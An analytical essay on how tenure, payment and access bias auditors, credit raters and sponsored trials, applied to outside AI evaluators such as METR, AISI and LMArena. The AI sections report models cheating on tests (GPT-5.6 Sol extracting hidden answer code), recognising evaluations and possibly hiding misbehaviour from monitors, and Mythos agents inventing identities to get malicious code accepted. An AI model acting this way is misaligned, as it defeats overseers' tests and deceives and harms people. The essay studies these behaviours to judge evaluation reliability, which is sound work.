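Many brands hire social auditors to check labour conditions in their suppliers' factories. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, social auditors had certified that the factory met a respected international standard for working conditions.

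*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what makes such auditors report more or fewer problems. It uses records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which shared them on condition of anonymity. The data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. All auditors answered the same yes-or-no questions on subjects such as child labour, working hours and blocked exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

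Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory. This keeps a team from looking strict merely because it visited bad factories. The researchers also adjusted for team size, the year, whether the audit was announced and how many times the factory had been audited before.

| Comparison | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
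| Team includes someone who audited the factory before, against a new team | 4% fewer |
| Factory or its agent pays, against the buyer pays | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, against all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, against all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Factory's fourth audit, against its first | 2.8 fewer |

Returning auditors found about 0.3 fewer violations per audit. Short and colleagues suggest that they look again where they found problems last time and come to see things as the managers do. Few people who ran auditing companies worried about sending the same person back, and several said it could make the audit faster and cheaper.

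Experience as an auditor had the opposite effect from experience with a particular factory. By the estimated curve, a team whose most senior member had five years at the auditing company would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose most senior member had one year. Each further year adds less, and years beyond about the ninth add nothing. A reader of AI evaluations could apply the same distinction by asking how many different systems an evaluator has tested, as well as how many versions of the system in question.

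Specific training helped too. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no significant difference. Mixed teams and all-female teams both did better than all-male teams, but the advantage of mixed teams over all-female ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Auditors said in interviews that most factory workers were women and talked more openly to female auditors, while male managers sometimes found it hard to open up to women.

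The 8% effect of payment is far smaller than the gap in Gujarat. One likely reason is that in Gujarat the plant both chose and paid its auditor. Here, the buyer nearly always decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay. Payment may do only modest harm when the payer can't choose the assessor, though the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

If the effects of payment and familiarity multiply, a returning auditor paid by the factory would report about 12% fewer violations than a new team paid by the buyer (5.7 instead of 6.5). This difference would hardly matter when comparing a good factory with a terrible one, but it could matter a lot if the missing violation were a locked emergency exit. An average can't show which violations auditors leave out.

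Nobody repeated the inspections, so a lower count could mean the factory had fewer violations that day. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and Short and colleagues found no sign that these assignments distorted the results. The payment comparison depends on factories where the payer changed between audits, and something else may have changed at the same time.

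The drop in reported violations over successive audits was much larger than the effect of familiarity or payment. Auditors reported 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, after adjusting for who conducted the audit and who paid. The factories may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned where auditors look. The same question arises when a developer's models do better on the same outside test with each version.

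### Ratings that defaults can check

Credit ratings, unlike factory counts, can be checked against a later outcome, because borrowers eventually repay or default. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. If the agency had learned something reassuring about them, they should also have defaulted less often, but they didn't.

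Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have similar published finances. The agency has rated one for fifteen years and puts it in a category where 2% of borrowers default. It puts the other, a new client, in a category where 4% default. If both kinds of company later default at a rate of 4%, the long relationship has led to a better rating than the first company's risk justifies.

Long relationships helped ratings most at companies with more reason to game the information they gave the agency, or to put pressure on it. Mählmann calls gaming the information "learning-to-gaming", and it can happen without any disloyalty from the agency, because a client who goes through the same assessment every year learns what the assessor rewards. An evaluator that tests many versions of an AI system likewise gives the developer many chances to learn its test.

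Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for bonds from companies with long rating relationships, and bond yields followed ratings less closely as relationships lengthened. They were more alert than the European doctors were to a funding disclosure, perhaps because investors lose their own money when they trust a rating too much.

The study's main weakness is again sorting. A company that gets an unlucky low rating may leave the agency, while one that gets a lucky high rating stays. Long relationships would then include many generous ratings even if the agency never became more lenient. Sorting explains less well why the benefit was larger for companies that had more reason to game or press the agency. Defaults are also rare, so the data could miss a small real difference in risk.

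Moody's, one of the two largest rating agencies, had switched from charging investors to charging issuers by 1970. Its rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), made the same switch in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. A recession or a run of weak borrowers should affect both agencies' ratings, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison.

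While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying in 1974, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers would probably pay higher fees or had lower credit quality, where Jiang and colleagues expected a stronger conflict of interest. If S&P had relaxed its standards for all bonds, ratings of the others should have risen too.

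That pattern makes payment a convincing explanation, but the evidence comes from one switch at one agency. S&P may have changed something else at the same time that mattered most for risky borrowers. Moody's ratings are also only a benchmark for how S&P's ratings changed, so the comparison can't establish which ratings were right. S&P could have been too harsh when investors paid and become more accurate when issuers did.

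Charging the people who use a verdict doesn't remove bias either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but face capital requirements that depend on ratings, so a better rating lets them hold the bond with less capital. A hospital that had already decided to buy an AI model, and needed only a favourable report to satisfy its insurer, would have a similar reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

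### Trials that the manufacturer sponsors

Medicine has the largest record of assessments where the funder wants a particular answer. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or device companies with studies that had other funding. The results are risk ratios, where 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more frequent in industry-sponsored studies.

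| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

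If, for example, 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The extra 16 would be 21% of the favourable sponsored results, and this share (1 − 1/1.27) is the same whatever the starting figure. It is a rough guide to how much to discount a favourable sponsored result, provided that the two groups of studies tested equally good products in equally demanding ways.

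Company-funded trials may succeed more often because a company knows its own drugs and can spend its money on the most promising ones, which wouldn't be bias. The review's ratio also includes the effects of weak comparison drugs and unpublished trials, and it can't show how much each of the three contributes. Cochrane grades the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

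In the table, sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that departed from their own results. This is harder to explain innocently than the other findings, because promising drugs would produce better results but not this mismatch. Although only six papers measured the mismatch, it is a good reason to read the measurements in a developer-paid AI evaluation before the summary.

The usual checks of study quality did not detect the difference. Sponsored and other studies looked similar in how researchers randomised patients, concealed upcoming treatment assignments, followed patients up and reported their chosen outcomes, and sponsored studies did better on blinding. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there is "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

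These checks examine how researchers ran a trial, not whether they asked a demanding question. An AI evaluator could likewise score every answer correctly and document everything, yet use attacks too mild to expose the danger. A reader who checks only the procedure would miss this, so it is better to ask who chose the test and what a harder one would have looked like.

Industry-funded research does sometimes use poorer methods. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, examined 39 meta-analyses from 2004, which pooled earlier studies to compare drugs. On a quality scale from 0 to 7, the median was 2.5 for the ten with industry support and 6 for the eighteen with non-profit support or none. The other eleven did not declare their support. Trials follow stricter and more familiar rules than meta-analyses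 do, which may be why sponsored trials do better on quality checks. AI evaluation has few settled rules, so readers can't assume that developer-paid work will follow standard methods.

Animal research provides a counterexample. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of laboratory studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, the average effect was 2.7 times as large in studies without industry money as in studies funded only by industry. Only three studies were funded only by industry, but the twelve with mixed funding gave almost the same result. Macleod (2014), in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, contrasts this with clinical trials, where industry funding leads to overstated results.

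A likely reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for trials in people, so a false success is very expensive. University researchers may have more to gain from a striking result. If so, what matters is why the payer wants the answer. A developer that pays an evaluator to find flaws before it chooses between two checkpoints has reason to want the truth. It may want something else from the same evaluator a month later, when the report will appear in a system card.

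### What carries over to AI

A company's business this year usually resembles its business last year, so most of what an auditor learns stays useful. AI developers release new versions more often than companies publish annual accounts, and a change in training can make old knowledge of a system obsolete. Suppose each round of assessment adds one unit of knowledge, and a share r of existing knowledge remains useful in the next round. After n rounds, the assessor has

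1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

units, which never exceeds 1/(1 − r). With an invented r of 0.9 for company accounts, the limit is 10 units, and an auditor has 2.7 after three rounds and 6.5 after ten. With r at 0.5 for AI versions, the limit is 2 units, and an evaluator already has 1.75 after three.

A new release doesn't end friendships between the evaluator's staff and the developer's. If the example is roughly right, an AI evaluator gets most of the benefit of tenure within a few versions, while the risk of leniency can keep growing. Johnson and colleagues' finding that audit firms do no worse after nine years therefore only weakly supports trusting an AI evaluator that has judged nine versions. However, the evaluator's knowledge of its own methods probably stays useful longer than its knowledge of the system, as do its stored results from old versions, which it needs to judge change.

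AI also has fewer events that expose a wrong verdict. Mählmann could show that better credit ratings did not go with fewer defaults, but accruals and violation counts show only what auditors let through or inspectors reported, not whether they were right. A model that passed its evaluation and then caused no known harm may have been safe, but it may also have met no capable attacker, or the developer may have added safeguards after the evaluation. An evaluator can therefore look better or worse over time without anyone knowing whether it has become more accurate.

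The effects of tenure and payment may also be too small to detect in the available AI data. If violation counts varied only by chance around an average of 6.5, a standard test would need roughly 380 audits under each kind of payer for an 80% chance of detecting an 8% difference. For the same chance of detecting a 4% difference between returning and new auditors, it would need about 1,500 audits by each group. The earlier count from system cards included only about 166 outside evaluations, and these did not share one checklist. Finding no difference between paid and unpaid AI evaluators today would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

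The law also requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor must find another. An AI developer that relies on voluntary evaluation can dismiss a strict evaluator without replacing it. Long relationships between AI developers and evaluators may therefore be more strongly selected for leniency than those in the audit data.

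## AI evaluations repeated across versions

A few AI evaluators have assessed the same developers' models often enough to have a track record. METR lists nine evaluations that included OpenAI's models between March 2023 and June 2026, and five that included Anthropic's up to September 2026. METR takes no payment for this work, so its record is more useful for judging the effects of long acquaintance and dependence on access than the effects of fees.

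When an evaluator changes its test between versions of a model and the score changes, the reader has to work out how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the test.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, then has AI models attempt the same tasks several times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

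METR fits a curve to each model's results:

predicted success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1 (both invented), the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project four hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

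Suppose METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals. Every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between two models' horizons would still be right. The constant bias cancels when the reader divides one horizon by another, as it does in the earlier error model when the reader subtracts one score from another. METR's series should therefore be better evidence about change than about level if its errors affect old and new models equally, but two events in early 2026 showed that they don't.

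### The January re-measurement

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. It also moved to different software for running the tests. It then published old and new horizons for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
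| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The models kept the same order on the new test, which supports the old claims about which model was better, but the size of the differences changed a lot. Between the later GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old test and 59-fold on the new one. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, it grew 2.1-fold on the old test and 1.5-fold on the new one. A reader who compared GPT-5's figure from the old test with Opus 4.5's from the new one would get 2.3-fold growth, more than on either test alone.

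METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, that is the difference between 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth. Both doubling times are within the uncertainty METR had already stated, but forecasts based on them would soon diverge.

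The safest way to link an old test to a new one is to run every old model on the new test. METR did this for only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. For the years before 2023, it had to join old estimates to new ones.

### The March correction

The second event was a mistake in the analysis, which METR explained in March 2026. Its fitting method had penalized steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so it exaggerated both growth and the latest levels. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

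A 20% cut matters less for the trend than it sounds, because with a doubling time of 131 days it equals about six weeks of progress. But the explanation also described several reasonable choices that could move the latest values further, because the test was nearly too easy for the best models. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on where a strong model starts to fail.

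Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, was the most sensitive. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for the model, its horizon fell to nine hours. The improved results lowered the horizon because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that it is hard to say by how much, which seems right.

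### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
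|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

By the first value, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Opus 4.6, and by the last, its horizon is more than 20 times as long. METR hadn't changed its scoring rule. The rule made little difference while models seldom cheated, but a large difference once one of them cheated often. An evaluator's bias can therefore drift as the model changes, even if its methods stay the same.

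METR said that none of the three values was a robust measurement. It still used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a sensible use of experience, which a newcomer would have found harder. But readers shouldn't count this judgment as new evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

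### What the series can support

The series strongly supports the claim that newer models complete longer software tasks than older ones, when the tasks have clear instructions and a computer can check the result. It gives moderate support to a doubling time of several months. A statement such as "this model's horizon is 12 hours" deserves much less weight.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid growth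 in the horizon could partly reflect models moving through that easier range.

The data are also of little use for forecasting the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of growth curve to METR's results and found that all four matched the past equally well but gave different forecasts.

In November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

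Those results fit a criticism from outside METR. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on the horizon chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the chart would predict. A hospital or a regulator therefore shouldn't read the horizon as the length of job it can hand over to AI. This doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because real work differs from test tasks in many ways.

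### Why scores stop being comparable

The simplest threat to a long series is saturation, where models succeed on nearly every task and two versions with the same score may differ greatly. METR called its enlarged suite nearly saturated soon after introducing it, and by May 2026 it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, which left the company less sure of its low risk rating.

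Test tasks can also leak into a model's training data. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's drop came mainly from a few public tasks that involve making a program run better. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time.

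The gain looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the gain was probably real and that a few tasks can change the result a lot. Private tasks would make such questions easier to settle, but an evaluator has to send them to the model, usually on the developer's servers, every time it runs the test.

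A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Suppose two successive versions both take a harmful shortcut in 10% of real jobs. The first never recognises a test, so the evaluator measures 10%. The second recognises half the tests and avoids the shortcut in those, so the evaluator measures 5% and reports that the problem has halved.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they might have learned to hide them. A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence of improvement unless the evaluator can also show that misbehaviour would have been caught. One way to show this is to plant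 known misbehaviour and check whether the monitors detect it.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts at a task. METR ran the same five models on its old tasks with its old and new scaffolds. Under the new scaffold, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, so Sonnet 4.5's lead over o3 grew from 30% to 110%. The intervals overlap widely and METR attributes most of the January changes to other causes, but o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly better with the old scaffold.

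METR could investigate this because it had recorded both setups. Most published scores don't include enough detail to do the same. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 reported results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. A reader who compares one evaluator's score from last year with another's from this year may mostly be measuring the difference between the evaluators.

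Finally, the human times used as the standard can change. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. According to its later analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Errors this large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Correcting for them might cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

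How hard the human testers try also matters. A discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers a different measure of an AI's horizon, based on the task length at which its success rate crosses that of people. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly matched METR's testers, but if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon by this measure would be only 35.9 minutes.

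Tests of judgement will make this problem worse. When METR's staff decide whether an AI-designed evaluation is useful, their answer depends on what they expect, and they may expect more next year. METR could guard against this by mixing old entries with new ones and having the same people score them all without knowing which model wrote each one.

### A version missing from the UK's series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI had also, for the first time, tested a model that could complete some expert-level tasks. Here too, models are clearly improving, but apprentice-level tasks will soon be too easy to show further progress.

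AISI's position also shows how much a returning evaluator can gain from access. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, and it used their findings to improve its defences. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a year later the company declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

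The previous version had done badly in AISI's tests. Across 122 cyber test runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them in runs with Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to get the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the tests didn't reflect commercial use.

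In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but without a pre-release test by AISI, the main evidence of change from the version that had caused trouble comes from the developer.

How to interpret a missing test depends on why it is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of versions are unsafe, and that a developer withholds 40% of those from testing but only 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 versions, it would withhold 80 unsafe and 80 safe ones, so a missing test would raise the chance that a version is unsafe to 50%. If the decision to withhold had nothing to do with safety, the chance would stay at 20%.

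It isn't clear which case applies to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic limited access to selected US organisations, which might explain the decision, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. If AISI gets the model later, it can complete its series and check the claimed improvement, though it will have missed the chance to find flaws before release.

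### LMArena and the choice of variants

A developer can control a series by withholding a version, or by submitting many versions and publishing the best. LMArena, a public site, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large developers could privately test many variants there before a release and choose which one appeared on the public leaderboard. In the most extreme case, Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

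Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. This advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. But if the variants differ in how friendly or confident they sound, the developer can also learn which style voters like and keep it. The model then stays high in the ranking without being more accurate or safer.

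LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, that all developers could submit models, and that the paper contained errors. It also said that one developer submitting more tests than another doesn't make the treatment unfair. Open access answers part of the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't help readers who want to know how many variants were tested for a published score. A count beside each score would give them that information.

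When Meta announced the Llama 4 models, an experimental variant tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena. The version that the public could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own policy. Anyone following versions first needs to check whether the ranked model is the one available to the public.

LMArena began as a university research project, became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. Visitors to its site still cast the votes that determine the scores, so a developer can't simply buy a higher one. But the company decides which models to show, how often to show them, and which results to publish, and some of the developers who benefit from these decisions are now its customers.

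### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Others can repeat the method behind a test score. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk, and those reviews depend more on METR's judgement.

The first review came in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered this claim for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a stated scope. METR saw the unredacted report and other private material, and agreed with the assessment.

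In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It could draw on time horizons it had already measured for four versions of Claude Opus, which also informed its view of how readily recent Anthropic models cheat. METR's experience with earlier versions clearly helped, because it had collected this evidence for other reasons and could reuse it at once. It broadly accepted that the risk was low. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, its main reservations were that a model able to recognise tests could weaken the evidence about its goals, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

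Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between them. This is good practice because readers can see which criticisms disappeared and what Anthropic changed to answer them. If METR had published only the final review, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a problem or METR had dropped the criticism without a fix.

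The May 2026 review was the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

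METR also objected that the report's reasoning focused on whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that. METR said that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

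METR accepted Anthropic's judgement of the level but rejected the argument for it. Reporting only that METR agreed would be accurate but would omit the more useful finding, because the next version might be more capable and Anthropic could defend it with the same weak argument. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR covered them in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still found the support inadequate.

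The May review rules out the earlier worry that a returning evaluator might never report problems. It is weaker evidence that METR would report a finding that could stop a release, because the finding in this review did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said that its models hadn't yet reached its threshold of speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. A stronger test came on 5 November, when METR published its review of the report's automated-research section after about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data.

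In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI), Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading, the line had already been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the finding deserves more weight because it went against both Anthropic's published position and METR's own expectations.

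An evaluator with access to a long run of versions is well placed to compare rates of change. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, so an evaluator who saw only public versions would have underestimated the change.

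METR also listed reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. That is consistent with its objections to the staff survey in May, even though this time the answers pointed towards greater risk.

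Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His agreement adds less support than a second opinion normally would, because he and METR had looked at the same internal data. Outsiders can't see most of that data. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

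## Terms between AI developers and outside evaluators

Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so Anthropic decided which of the facts supporting METR's conclusions the public would see. The conclusions are METR's own, and METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore comes with a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

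Terms like these differ a lot, even between two jobs that an evaluator does for the same developer. The table compares the main arrangements up to late November 2026. Developers normally charge for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so free tokens are in effect a gift of computing.

| Arrangement | Fee from the developer | Other ties | Access | Control of publication | Reported |
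|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from 2024 | Yes, from OpenAI | OpenAI could see most problems and answers | Epoch tests models itself | Contract delayed disclosure of the funding | Scores, including one well below OpenAI's own |
| METR's review of four developers, early 2026 | None | Free tokens | Internal models and private data | Companies could redact private facts or quit unannounced | Small rogue deployments plausible |
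| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | None | Free tokens | Remote access, with the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text | Frequent cheating, no robust score |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | None to METR | Free tokens | Six days on site | OpenAI redacted private facts and commented on the draft | Account of the agents' behaviour |
| METR on Anthropic's pace of development, November 2026 | None | Free tokens | Private data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact private facts | Progress about twice as fast |
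| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | None | Earlier reviews, free tokens | Close to an employee's | No veto, narrow redactions | None yet |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Yes | Joint business group | Still under discussion | Anthropic can approve new evaluators' reports | None yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Earlier joint research | Six staff for four months, within set limits | OpenAI can request redactions | None yet |
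| METR at OpenAI | None | Earlier evaluations, free tokens | One large training run | Unclear | None yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI supplies computing | Follow-up planned for 2027 | Six weeks, selected models and tests | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | None yet |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Reported takeover interest | Model internals | Will publish some findings | None yet |

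### An evaluator that refuses a fee

METR says in *Featured Research*, a list of its risk assessments, that it accepts no compensation for this work. Its money comes from foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute and other donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, it had been open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

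The UK institute helps fund METR and tests many of the same models, so that funding is relevant when weighing agreement between the two.

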